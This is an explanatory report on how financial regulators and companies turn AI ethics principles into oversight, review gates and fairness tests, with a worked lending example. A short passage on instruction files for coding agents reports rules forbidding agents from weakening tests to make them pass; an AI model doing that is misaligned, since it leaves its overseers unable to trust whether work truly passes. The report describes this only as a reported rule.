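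MAS then decided it needed something firmer. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* attributes the change to newer forms of AI, which move faster than the systems FEAT was written for and reach deeper into banks' daily work. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines for every financial institution. They covered oversight, risk management systems, controls over the life of an AI system, and the skills and capacity a firm needs, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). In March 2026 a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other companies published a toolkit with MAS, including a handbook on putting AI risk management into operation. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that case studies accompanied it. Firms therefore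 had worked examples before the final text, whereas British firms waited three and a half years for worked examples.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The requirements on oversight and risk management systems take effect a year later, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities in October 2028. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms may adapt their approach to their own risks. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence and brings no fine in itself, but MAS can consider a breach when it assesses an institution's risk, and that assessment affects how closely MAS supervises the institution.

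The best-known expectation in the new guidelines is that a firm is accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide, which CNA made the headline of *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The principle has barely changed since 2018, when FEAT already held firms accountable for externally sourced models, but banks now have a date by which they need procedures that an inspector can look at.

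### How long it took

| | British finance | American insurance | Singaporean finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | March 2023 | August 2020 | November 2018 |
| First AI-specific text that an examiner could use | October 2026, examples of good and poor practice | December 2023, model bulletin, once a state adopts it | October 2027, first part of the guidelines |
| Time between them | 3 years 7 months | 3 years 4 months | 8 years 11 months |
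| What supervisors reported | Weak oversight, unclear accountability, gaps in monitoring | Widespread use of AI, little yet on conduct | Good practices at a group of banks |
| Did firms ask for detail? | Yes, mainly on how existing rules apply | Yes, as guidance and not as a model law | They helped to write it |

The gaps are a poor basis for ranking the three countries. British supervisors could use the Consumer Duty against a harmful AI system from July 2023, long before they published examples, and MAS could always inspect a bank's models under its general powers. Singapore also started earliest, when far fewer firms had anything to examine, and its banks had tested methods for fairness years before the guidelines were issued. The American bulletin has the shortest gap, but its date is when a template was adopted, and examiners had no common tool to go with it until the pilot began 27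 months later.

All three regulators eventually issued more detail than they began with. This supports the critics' view that principles alone did not tell firms enough. But each regulator kept its principles and added examples, document lists or test methods under a broad duty, which is close to what Braithwaite recommended for complex fields.

### Flexibility, delay and exposure

One argument for flexible principles is that the technology changes quickly. The FCA could apply the Consumer Duty to AI agents without amending it, and it published its expectations for agents within weeks of its October paper. MAS's guidelines also cover agents, but *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS already plans to consult firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need. That consultation will open before the life-cycle requirements take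 effect.

Firms disagree about how much more guidance they want. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, an industry body's response to the Mills Review, asks for "targeted clarity" on particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some members wanted illustrative, non-binding examples. Others insisted that anything new should address a clearly defined problem backed by evidence, perhaps because they have seen examples become requirements once supervisors start quoting them. A big bank with a large legal department can handle uncertainty more easily than a small lender. The Mills Review raised the concern that the fixed costs of AI would favour large incumbents anyway, and a vague duty that every firm has to interpret for itself probably adds to those costs.

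The evidence that uncertainty delays good uses is weaker than the complaint suggests. In the 2026 British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, so uncertainty doesn't seem to have stopped adoption. Only 2%, about two firms, gave agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. Industry witnesses could reasonably say that these more autonomous uses are the "high-end" adoption they meant. But JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make its own trading decisions either, and a firm may not trust an agent with its money even when the rules are clear.

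The FCA's October paper allows a rough test of whether unclear rules were holding firms back. If they were, adoption at similar firms should rise faster from now on in the uses the paper covers than in uses it doesn't. A general rise across all uses would be stronger evidence of better AI than of better guidance.

It is just as hard to tell whether consumers were left exposed. The Treasury Committee relied largely on submissions and oral evidence, which can show that a risk exists but not how many customers lost money. The FCA's later findings make the committee's warning look better founded, since a firm with unclear accountability and patchy monitoring may not notice that it is harming anyone. Still, detailed rules would not necessarily have prevented this. American federal agencies failed to publish inventories even when ordered to, and a bank can neglect a precise duty as well as a broad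 one. The FCA's delay in giving examples is harder to defend than its choice of principles. It heard in early 2025 that firms wanted to know how existing rules applied, but took most of two years to show them in any detail.

Guidance addressed to individual firms cannot reduce some risks. If dozens of banks depend on the same three suppliers, one faulty software update could disrupt all of them at once, even if each bank chose its suppliers sensibly. The Mills Review considered these shared dependencies the most important change for the FCA to watch, and they fall outside the supervision of individual firms. A bank can follow every principle on transparency, fairness and accountability without reducing this risk. Using the powers over AI and cloud vendors, as the Treasury Committee has urged, would address it more directly than further guidance for banks could.

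## Giving someone in the company authority to apply the principles

British financial firms must name executives responsible for parts of the business, yet the FCA found that accountability for AI was unclear. A named executive rarely checks a chat assistant before launch, and may never hear that an engineer had doubts about it. A company that adopts an AI charter therefore has to decide who is in charge of it, whether they can hold back a product, whom they report to and how other staff can raise concerns.

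### What the company has to decide

Authority can go to a person or a committee. The 2021 article *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* describes a design in which an advisory council at the top brings in outside views and a review board, led by the chief data or AI officer, evaluates projects in progress. A weakness is that this officer may also run the teams whose projects the board reviews. The drug company AstraZeneca set up a board for high-risk uses of AI and an internal advisory service, according to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

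The charter owner's power matters more than their job title. Suppose that a week before a bank launches its assistant, the owner finds that customers with small phones can't see the notice saying that they are talking to a machine. If the owner can only advise, the product manager can launch anyway unless the owner persuades an executive to intervene. If the launch needs the owner's signature, it waits until the owner signs or the product manager persuades an executive to override them, and that executive is then responsible for the decision.

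Who the owner of the principles reports to affects how freely they can use their authority. An owner who reports to the head of product has to ask their own boss to miss a deadline. Reporting to the risk department, the lawyers or the board avoids this, but the owner may then hear about new products too late to change them.

### What staff at 24 financial organisations thought mattered

Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* reports on interviews by Kelley, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, with 49 people who worked directly with AI at 24 banks in 11 countries. Twenty-three of the 49 worked in Canada. Kelley interviewed them between December 2019 and July 2020, when most of the principles were new. Kelley asked about seven conditions that earlier research had linked to effective business codes, and identified four more from the interviews.

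| Condition | What staff reported |
|---|---|
| Communication | About two-thirds wanted all AI staff to know the principles, and the rest would focus on managers and executives |
| Management support | About 60% mentioned the support of local managers |
| Training | Two-thirds of the organisations had a programme |
| An ethics officer or office | A quarter of participants named one responsible person, and three-quarters a group |
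| A way to report problems | Hotlines existed, but mainly suited deliberate misconduct |
| Enforcement | About a quarter of the organisations used audits, and nobody knew of a reward specific to AI |
| Measurement | Three participants said their organisation measured adherence |
| Technical processes | Just over half had, or were developing, checklists or assessments |
| Technical infrastructure | A quarter of the organisations had a complete list of their AI projects |
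| Organisational structure | About half had a central AI team and thought it helped |
| An interdisciplinary approach | Almost 80% valued outside experts, such as academics and AI suppliers |

No participant said that the company's existing ethics office managed the AI principles. That office knows how to run hotlines and investigations, but participants thought a hotline would be little use for most problems with AI. Almost all would have called one about deliberate misuse, but they knew of no formal way to report a model that had turned out to be unfair by accident. One executive doubted that a hotline could work because fairness is so hard to grasp. Several said they would go to someone senior, which may be harder for a junior data scientist.

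About two-thirds thought that deliberate breaches could lead to the usual penalties, and an executive in Singapore described conduct points that reduce a bonus. About half expected accidental breaches to lead to an investigation but no direct penalty. This distinction seems sensible, because engineers who expect to be punished for honest mistakes have a reason not to look for bias in their own models.

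Kelley classed a condition as important if more than half of the participants discussed it. This measures how often staff thought of a condition, so it favours common ones. For example, few people could say whether measurement helped, because hardly any of their employers had tried it. Kelley also did not test whether staff behaved differently at organisations that met more of the conditions.

The eleven do not include the power to refuse a launch, although some firms had panels for what one executive called "the hard decisions". A manager on the largest data science team at a Singaporean organisation said his team could set guidelines for smaller teams but could not enforce them. He thought this was the biggest ethics risk.

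### When the owner can only persuade

The effects of lacking this authority are clearer at technology companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom were working or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and on about 40 hours spent at industry talks and events in 2022. It concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were disconnected from one another, although colleagues were mostly friendly to the ethics staff. Product teams said they wanted to help but had to get to launch.

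Ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes and no budget of their own. If a fairness test needed new data, or people to relabel old data, they sometimes had to ask the product team to pay for it. Teams often consulted them after training a model, when only small changes were still possible.

Company targets made this worse. Staff earned promotion by improving figures such as revenue or monthly users, none of which reflected harms the company had avoided. One intern had to find evidence that leaving a product unchanged would cost the company more than making it safer, and never saw anyone produce such evidence. When ethics staff recommended fairness tests, engineers asked what counted as a passing score, and often there was no agreed answer.

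Reorganisations then broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

The people who pressed an issue carried much of the risk themselves. One had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to become an unprotected whistleblower if a problem surfaced near a launch. Several thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds, and many pointed to the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

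A small minority of participants described a more formal process, in which their companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and a committee reviewed sensitive uses. These participants mostly approved of the process. It also makes the product team responsible for approaching the reviewers.

### "Minimum viable ethics"

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) studied how ethics staff get results anyway. They interviewed 26 people at eight US technology companies between February and July 2023. The title plays on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release.

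These ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got a fairness metric built into the platform its company uses to test product changes, but could not make anyone act on the results. Fixing a problem was more likely than measuring it to conflict with a product team's goals, and the product team usually made the final decision.

They got furthest when they could present an ethical problem as something else:

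- **A legal risk.** One participant said that a single lawyer who declares something a legal requirement can override any amount of executive disagreement.
- **A product fault.** Some made their case in the product teams' own language and metrics, as a way to give users a better experience.
- **A crisis.** Ahead of an election, or after bad press, companies temporarily gave ethics staff more control.

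These arguments led to real changes, but they also determined which problems received attention. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix approved if it hurt the product and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term. Fixes for problems that affected few users were also hard to justify. One engineer wanted to promote better local civic content, but the product team resisted because it was too small a share of content to affect the team's main targets.

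Formal release reviews gave ethics staff more bargaining power. At some companies, named people had to approve each stage of a release, and product teams had to make essential changes before it but could leave less urgent fixes for a later version. But one scientist at a company with well-defined procedures was told "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think" before a major launch, so a company can have a review procedure and still exempt its most important launches.

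Several participants did not want the final say. One was frustrated that product teams cut corners on ethics, yet thought product managers should decide because they also have to weigh costs and benefits to users. This is a reasonable argument against an absolute veto, because someone whose only job is to prevent harm has little to gain from approving a useful product and may block too many of them. It is a weaker argument against a required signature that a senior executive can override, because the executive can still weigh the benefits.

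### What has changed since

The fieldwork for these studies ended in 2023, and the review of 161 industry studies found more formal testing and documentation after that. More companies may also have given someone authority to apply their principles. The newer evidence suggests that the principles are now widely known, but shows less about who can act on them.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024. Of the 307 who had experience developing AI, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and privacy as an AI principle, 89% with transparency, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law, the least familiar principle. About 68% said they "always" or "often" considered AI ethics principles in their work, and 12% said they "rarely" or "never" did.

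Managers reported the most familiarity with the principles, and security specialists reported the least with most of them, but the differences between roles were small enough to be due to chance. A real gap would be worrying, since security staff often have a say in releases. Familiarity with government initiatives such as the EU AI Act predicted familiarity with the principles better than role did. On five-point scales, people who scored one point higher on the initiatives scored about 0.4 points higher on the principles. People may learn the principles from laws, or people who care about ethics may read about both.

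These answers measure awareness and intentions. An engineer can consider fairness every day and still have no way to delay a launch.

*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) uses information that the AI Company Data Initiative collected on 2,972 companies, mostly from their own published documents.

| What companies disclose | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
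| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Alignment with a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| No impact assessment of any kind for AI | 72% |

About 1,190 companies therefore reported oversight at the top, but only about 370 reported a policy on human oversight of the systems themselves. Some of this gap probably reflects publishing habits, since annual reports usually cover board committees but not internal launch rules. The initiative used a language model to extract the information and had people check at least 10% of the sample. It counted only explicit statements, so some companies may have policies that their documents don't mention. But the sample favoured large companies, which can better afford such policies, so the shares for all companies may well be lower.

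An organisation can also have a policy without anyone checking what happens. *Sceptical by design* (Blasco-Arcas and Lee, 2026) reports that three in four organisations have a policy on using AI, but that most do not check how accurate their systems are or whether people misuse them. Staff may not know whether a review exists. In *Responsible AI readiness in a humanitarian and development ecosystem*, a survey of 83 people, 18% said their organisation had independent ethics review for digital or AI projects, 34% said it did not, and 48% did not know.

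Launch reviews also don't cover everyday use of generative AI. Any employee can now paste a customer's complaint into a chat tool and send out the reply unchecked. *Why Good AI Principles Don't Always Change Behaviour* (Checkpoint eLearning, 2026) describes interviews about such use with senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology, published in June 2026 by the Institute of Business Ethics and its research partner Acteon. The leaders gave several reasons why conduct departs from the principles. Many said their organisations put little emphasis on training people to think critically about AI output, and some thought that adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. Some admitted that they had no clear way to verify how individuals used it.

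Cambridge Network's *New research* describes a study that identified three tensions: between enabling staff and controlling them, between approving a technology and holding people accountable for using it, and between efficiency and culture. The second is especially relevant to the charter's owner, because employees may take the owner's approval of a chat tool as permission to stop checking its answers. An owner who only approves tools would miss this, so someone also needs authority over training and how line managers supervise the work.

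### Do the interviews exaggerate the problem?

Critics can reasonably object that these studies rely on frustrated people. Ethics staff want products to change, and almost anyone with that job will feel short of power. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Like Ahlawat and colleagues, they asked participants to suggest others, which can fill a sample with like-minded people. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants had been laid off.

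Selection may also have led these studies to understate problems. Many people declined to speak to Ali and colleagues because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and some of them may have had worse stories. Kelley first contacted the people who led AI ethics at each firm. They had reason to describe their own programmes favourably, but they still reported missing inventories and no clear route for raising accidental problems.

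Evidence from other staff is more useful here. Only five of the 414 people in the 2024 survey were ethicists or legal staff, and its results are more positive, with about two-thirds regularly considering the principles. But Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues interviewed managers and executives for *Bridging the gap* and found that companies had implemented principles less widely than one might expect. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes research in which engineers recognised the risks but said workplace culture kept them from acting. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms about their companies' responsible AI teams. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of such a team.

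Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but those product managers had no grievance to air. The interviews are therefore a poor guide to how common powerless ethics teams are, but they are more useful for understanding how such teams lose arguments, because people in other jobs describe the same pressures.

### Signs that ownership is nominal

A board member or regulator can judge largely from records whether a charter's owner has real authority.

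| Sign | What to ask for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | Last year's spending on tests, data and staff, and who approved it | A small firm with two simple systems may need only a few days of someone's time |
| No recorded refusals | A list of reviews, with every required change, delay, refusal and override | Teams may fix problems before a formal decision |
| Review after launch | The dates of first review and release for the last ten products | Some faults appear only in use, so a later review is sensible if an early one also took place |
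| Repeated reorganisation | The number of managers the owner has had in two years | The whole company may be reorganising |

A lack of refusals is weak evidence about a reviewer's independence unless there have been many reviews. Suppose an independent reviewer would refuse 2% of products. The chance of no refusals in 30 reviews is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a small company with none has shown very little either way. In 300 reviews the chance is about 0.2%, so a large company with none should explain why. Required changes and delays are more common than refusals, so they are better evidence when there have been few reviews.

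Overrides are worth counting separately. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that companies with a bias metric built into their testing platform track how often the metric crosses its threshold and the company approves the update anyway.

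## Turning a principle into requirements and controls

A company can count overrides only after somebody has chosen a metric and set a threshold for it. Even an owner who can block any launch needs a more definite rule than "AI should be fair". A reviewer who rejects a product on that principle alone will probably lose the argument to a product manager who thinks the product is already fair. Companies turn the principle into a working check through a series of smaller decisions.

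### From a sentence to a release check

Suppose a lender has that principle in its charter and uses a model to approve or refuse loans. It could turn the principle into requirements and controls in nine steps.

| Step | What the lender writes or builds | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI should be fair | Staff have no agreed aim |
| Goal | The loan model does not disadvantage applicants because of sex, race or age | Staff disagree about which systems and people the principle covers |
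| Requirement | The model team compares results across groups before every release | Testing depends on who remembers |
| Measure | Each group's approval rate, divided by the highest group's rate | Two teams test different things |
| Threshold | At least 0.80 | Any result can count as acceptable |
| Owner | The head of credit risk | Each team assumes another team is checking |
| Release gate | The deployment software blocks the model until the owner signs the result | The model goes live before anyone reads the result |
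| Record | The result, the choice of test, the reasons and any exception | Nobody can reconstruct the decision later |
| Review | A new test every six months, and whenever the model or the applicants change | A model that passed at launch drifts out of line |

The release gate is the first control because it is the first step that can stop a launch. A lender that has completed only the first six steps has a well-written policy but can still launch an untested model. The review is easy to neglect because skipping it causes no visible failure. But if the lender tests the model on middle-aged homeowners and then starts advertising to students, the old result is weak evidence of how the model performs on the new applicants.

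Most of these steps take organisation more than judgement. The measure and the threshold are harder, because reasonable people disagree about what fairness requires.

### Which test of fairness?

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. The model approves 500 applicants in group A and 380 in group B. In group A, 600 applicants are creditworthy, meaning they would repay, and the model approves 450 of them. In group B, 460 are creditworthy, and the model approves 345 of them.

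| Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all applicants does the model approve? | 50% | 38% |
| What share of creditworthy applicants does it approve? | 75% | 75% |
| What share of the other applicants does it approve? | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| What share of approved applicants are creditworthy? | 90% | 91% |

American agencies have long used a four-fifths test as a rough sign of discrimination in hiring. Under this test, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Here the ratio is 38 / 50 = 0.76, so the model fails. But if fairness means treating creditworthy people equally, the model passes, because it approves exactly three-quarters of them in each group.

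The best argument for comparing overall approval rates is that group B's lower share of creditworthy applicants may result from discrimination, for example in pay. A test that takes creditworthiness as given would miss this. The lender also knows whom it approved, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The figures of 150 creditworthy people refused in group A and 115 in group B are therefore estimates, and they may have the same bias as the data that trained the model.

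The opposing argument is that even a perfect lender would fail the four-fifths test. If it approved every creditworthy applicant and nobody else, it would approve 600 people in group A and 460 in group B, a ratio of 0.77. The lender in the example would have to approve 20 more people in group B to pass without changing its decisions for group A. If those 20 are creditworthy, the approval rate for creditworthy applicants rises to 79% in group B, which is higher than the rate in group A. If they are not, the lender gives 20 people loans they will fail to repay.

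Both tests miss the difference in the third row of the table, where the model is almost twice as likely to approve a group A applicant who won't repay as a group B applicant who won't. If the lender could identify and refuse 25 of the 50 such people approved in group A, the ratio would rise to 380 / 475 = 0.80, and the rates in the second and third rows would be about equal for the two groups. The lender may not be able to do this, since the model presumably approved those people because they looked like good risks. But a lender that stopped after passing one test would not have checked whether it could.

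Someone has to choose which test to use, because the principle doesn't specify one, and discrimination law may rule out some options. A good record would include all four results, the reason for preferring one test, the name of the person who decided and the evidence that would change their mind. For instance, the lender might treat a low approval ratio as a reason to investigate, and unequal treatment of creditworthy applicants as a reason to block the release. An applicant's lawyer could still dispute that choice, but the record would give them specific reasons to respond to.

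### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is the best documented case of a company turning its principles into requirements. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published the second, edited for outside readers, in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). The second version breaks the company's six principles into 17 goals. Fourteen have numbered requirements, 87 in all, and the other three refer teams to existing company policies on privacy, security and accessibility. In its announcement, Microsoft (2022) contrasted this approach with "the high-level principles that have dominated the AI landscape".

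The transparency principle, "AI systems should be understandable", became three goals with 14 requirements in the Standard. One goal covers systems that inform decisions about people. The team must identify who will use the output and whom the decisions affect, design the system so that both groups can interpret it, and choose a way to test whether they can. The team must therefore consider people such as refused loan applicants, who had no obvious claim under the principle alone. Another goal covers systems that people could mistake for a human. The team must tell users that they are dealing with AI and evaluate whether users have been informed.

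The fairness principle also became three goals, covering quality of service, the allocation of resources and opportunities, and stereotyping. The allocation goal applies to finance, employment, housing and four other fields. Before evaluating a system, the team must set, for each metric, a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. Microsoft requires this comparison but lets each team decide how large a gap to accept. If the system exceeds the maximum, the team must reconsider the design, document any "justifiable factors" behind the remaining gap, and tell customers about that gap.

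A Microsoft team that built the lender's model would thus have to report the ratio of 0.76. It could argue that differences in creditworthiness justified the gap, and the allocation goal would not block the launch. The team would probably face another check, because Microsoft gives extra scrutiny to systems that affect people's life opportunities. Microsoft calls these sensitive uses in its description of its process for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about them. The office has also placed specific limits on some uses, known as restricted uses.

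The Standard is less strict at the release gate than its length might suggest. If a system misses its release criteria for human oversight or for helping people understand decisions, the team consults its reviewers and writes a plan to manage the gap until it can be closed. This is sensible for a small shortfall, but a team could launch with a serious one and a well-written plan. The firmer checks come at other points:

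- Teams need their reviewers' approval of an impact assessment before development starts.
- A team that can't reach its acceptable error rates has to reassess what the system is for.
- If evidence shows that a system does not do its job, the team must withdraw that use, close the gap or discontinue the system.
- When a sensitive use brings extra quality requirements and the system misses them, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed.

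The impact assessment is the main record. Microsoft's template for its teams has a table of the potential benefits and harms to the people each use affects. Teams must update the assessment at least once a year, when they add a use, and before each new release stage.

### Limits on reading faces

Microsoft announced its best-known product restrictions alongside the 2022 Standard. It said it would retire Azure Face features meant to infer people's emotional states, or attributes such as gender and age, from their faces. Customers had to apply to use its facial recognition and explain their purpose, and existing customers had a year to do so. Microsoft kept some of the retired features for controlled uses that help disabled people, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people.

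The restriction on emotion features follows closely from the goal on fitness for purpose, which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents the intended concept. Scientists don't agree on what emotions are, or on whether faces reveal them reliably across cultures, so a team would struggle to defend a score for "anger". Microsoft therefore changed a product that customers were already using.

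It is harder to show that the Standard caused the change. In 2020, Google had already held back new services for reading emotion, and IBM had announced its withdrawal from facial recognition. Microsoft might have made the change without the Standard, although the Standard gave its staff a general test they could apply to the next such product.

### Microsoft's latest figures

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company's sensitive uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 from July 2025 to June 2026. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. About 10% of those custom systems, or roughly 13, were for financial services.

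Microsoft also received nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review in the same twelve months, or about ten every working day. Staff answer a short set of factual questions, and a tool selects the requirements that apply. American agencies could also classify their own systems, and some used this power to take systems out of scope. Microsoft says it has added quality checks, but it doesn't report how often they change a classification.

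The report gives no count of the refusals, delays or required changes that resulted from these reviews. Its case studies cover products that Microsoft released, though they include some trade-offs. Testers found that an image generator sometimes added children to scenes when the user had not asked for them. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. Microsoft also said in an earlier report on AI governance that it had declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

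Microsoft's principles have barely changed since 2018, but it has had to revise its requirements repeatedly. It added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on newer capabilities in 2024 and 2025, and has now restructured the whole Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams contributed, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements that always apply and others for specific scenarios, which the company can update separately. Few organisations have the resources for this, and a small lender that copied the 2022 text would also have to keep it current.

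### Google's reviews and refusals

Google's early reviews led to a refusal with a documented date, reason and cost, which is rare. *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters article published by Euronews and based on interviews with ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM, reports that a financial firm asked Google's cloud business in September 2020 about using AI to decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it.

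Lemonaid, a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, reviewed potential deals. After weeks of discussion it voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. It then adopted a policy of declining all deals related to creditworthiness until research on bias had caught up. Lemonaid had first applied a vague principle to one case, as a court applies a legal standard, and then turned its decision into a rule that the next sales team with a similar client could look up.

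Google's company-wide council of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers held back new services for reading emotion, partly because facial expressions mean different things in different cultures. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, began reviewing an existing service, released in 2015, that sorted photographs of people by four expressions, including joy and anger.

Early in the pandemic, IBM's board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client that wanted facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. The board decided that manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy. Microsoft's panel spent more than two years reviewing software that imitates a person's voice, then approved it on condition that the speaker's consent is verified. Both accounts come from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who chose which cases to describe, but the IBM case still shows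 that reviewers could refuse a client.

Google later reported that its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the AI principles, did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot (OODA Loop, *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*). The team then lost its founder and leader, and Google moved 90% of the team's staff to the trust and safety department (Digital Watch, *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*). A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

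Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the present arrangement. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through the company's launch software, expert risk reviews and several launch forums. The report mentions more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which specialists tried to make products misbehave. Its description of the forums doesn't include how many launches they examined, changed or refused. The 500 reviews and 350 exercises are different activities, so comparing the figures can't show whether scrutiny has grown or shrunk.

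### Principles in instructions for coding agents

Some developers now write requirements in instruction files, stored alongside the code, for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand.

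They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. The models' errors in both directions nearly cancel out, so correcting for them would lower the share of files to about 38%.

| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency and explainability | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
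| Contestability | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% |

The instructions are often very concrete. Some forbid the agent from weakening a test to make it pass, and others require it to stop and ask when a task is unclear. This partly answers the complaint that principles are too abstract to use, but developers mostly wrote instructions for the parts that are easy to turn into engineering tasks. Gao and colleagues closely read 93 files on fairness and found instructions about translation, support for disabled users and plain wording. None of the 93 dealt with discrimination or bias, which was the lender's problem, although the Australian principle explicitly covers unfair discrimination.

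Accountability also narrowed. Of 95 files examined, 57 required a human to approve the agent's actions beforehand, but only 15 required a human to review the output. Fifteen files on transparency covered crediting AI for its contributions, and six of them instructed the agent to remove the credit.

The study examined written instructions but did not test whether agents obey them. It also counts any instruction that matches a principle, and many developers who wrote "never publish passwords" were probably thinking about security, not ethics. That instruction is a requirement, while a script that scans each change and blocks any that contains a password is a control. Most of these projects had only written instructions. Files that can enforce a limit automatically, such as scripts that run before an action or settings that deny permission, made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related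 statements, although the researchers may have missed some because a script can block an action without stating why.

### Do checklists and toolkits help?

Checklists and toolkits take less work than a 27-page standard, and many companies start with them. There is little direct evidence of how they affect AI products. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. The practitioners thought a checklist could formalise improvised work and support people who were already raising concerns, but that it would need to fit their existing workflow. These are staff expectations, not evidence that checklists make products less biased. Gao and colleagues cite a warning from Madaio's work that completing the items can replace attention to the wider concern, and their own finding on fairness and translation is consistent with it.

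Documentation forms have a related weakness. Gao and colleagues also cite research by Heger and colleagues, who found that practitioners struggled to connect questions about their datasets to responsible AI. People can complete such a form accurately without noticing a problem.

Toolkits are mostly software for calculating measures such as those in the lender example, which saves work and makes arithmetic errors less likely. Microsoft's Standard recommends one of them, Fairlearn, for measuring and reducing gaps between groups. A toolkit could calculate all four rows of the lender's table in seconds, but the lender would still have to choose between them. In 2023 Wong, Madaio and Merrill analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits and found that most treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers, with little help on involving the people affected or persuading others in the company.

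Medicine has better data on checklists. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist. Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% when 101 Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists, a change that could be due to chance. Neither study had a comparison group, and the Ontario hospitals started with a lower death rate. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the eight hospitals had volunteered and trained their teams, while many in Ontario were meeting a requirement to report checklist use. An AI checklist that staff complete only because it is required will probably have as little effect.

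### How controls decay

A control that works at first can gradually turn into box-ticking, and this most often starts with copying. A team writing an impact assessment opens the one for its last product and changes the name. This is reasonable if the products really are alike, and a company encourages it by requiring a new assessment for every small release. The lender can look for harms described in identical words across unrelated products. It can also ask each team what it changed in the product because of the assessment. If teams never change anything, the assessments are serving only as records.

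Teams can also choose a test because their model passes it. The lender's model fails the test on approval rates and passes the one on creditworthy applicants, so a team with a deadline has a reason to choose the second. Repeating a test until the model passes can have the same effect. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a model whose true approval ratio is 0.76 will score 0.80 or better by chance in about one sample out of six. A team that tries five fresh samples has a 58% chance of at least one pass, and may honestly believe that the earlier failures were flukes. The lender can prevent this by fixing the measure, the threshold and the sample before anyone sees a result, and by recording every run. Microsoft's allocation goal puts these steps in the right order, but a team that has to set its own threshold can still pick one it expects to meet.

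Reviews that never end in refusal may have become a formality, particularly if reviewers see ten cases a day. But refusals can also become rare because a principle is working. Once Google Cloud had its policy on creditworthiness, sales staff had little reason to bring deals in that area to Lemonaid, so Lemonaid's refusals would have fallen even as the policy affected more clients. A company could publish how many submissions it approved unchanged, approved with changes, delayed and refused, without naming clients. The lender can also test its own review process by submitting a model deliberately built to fail, without warning the reviewers.

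## Auditing conduct against principles

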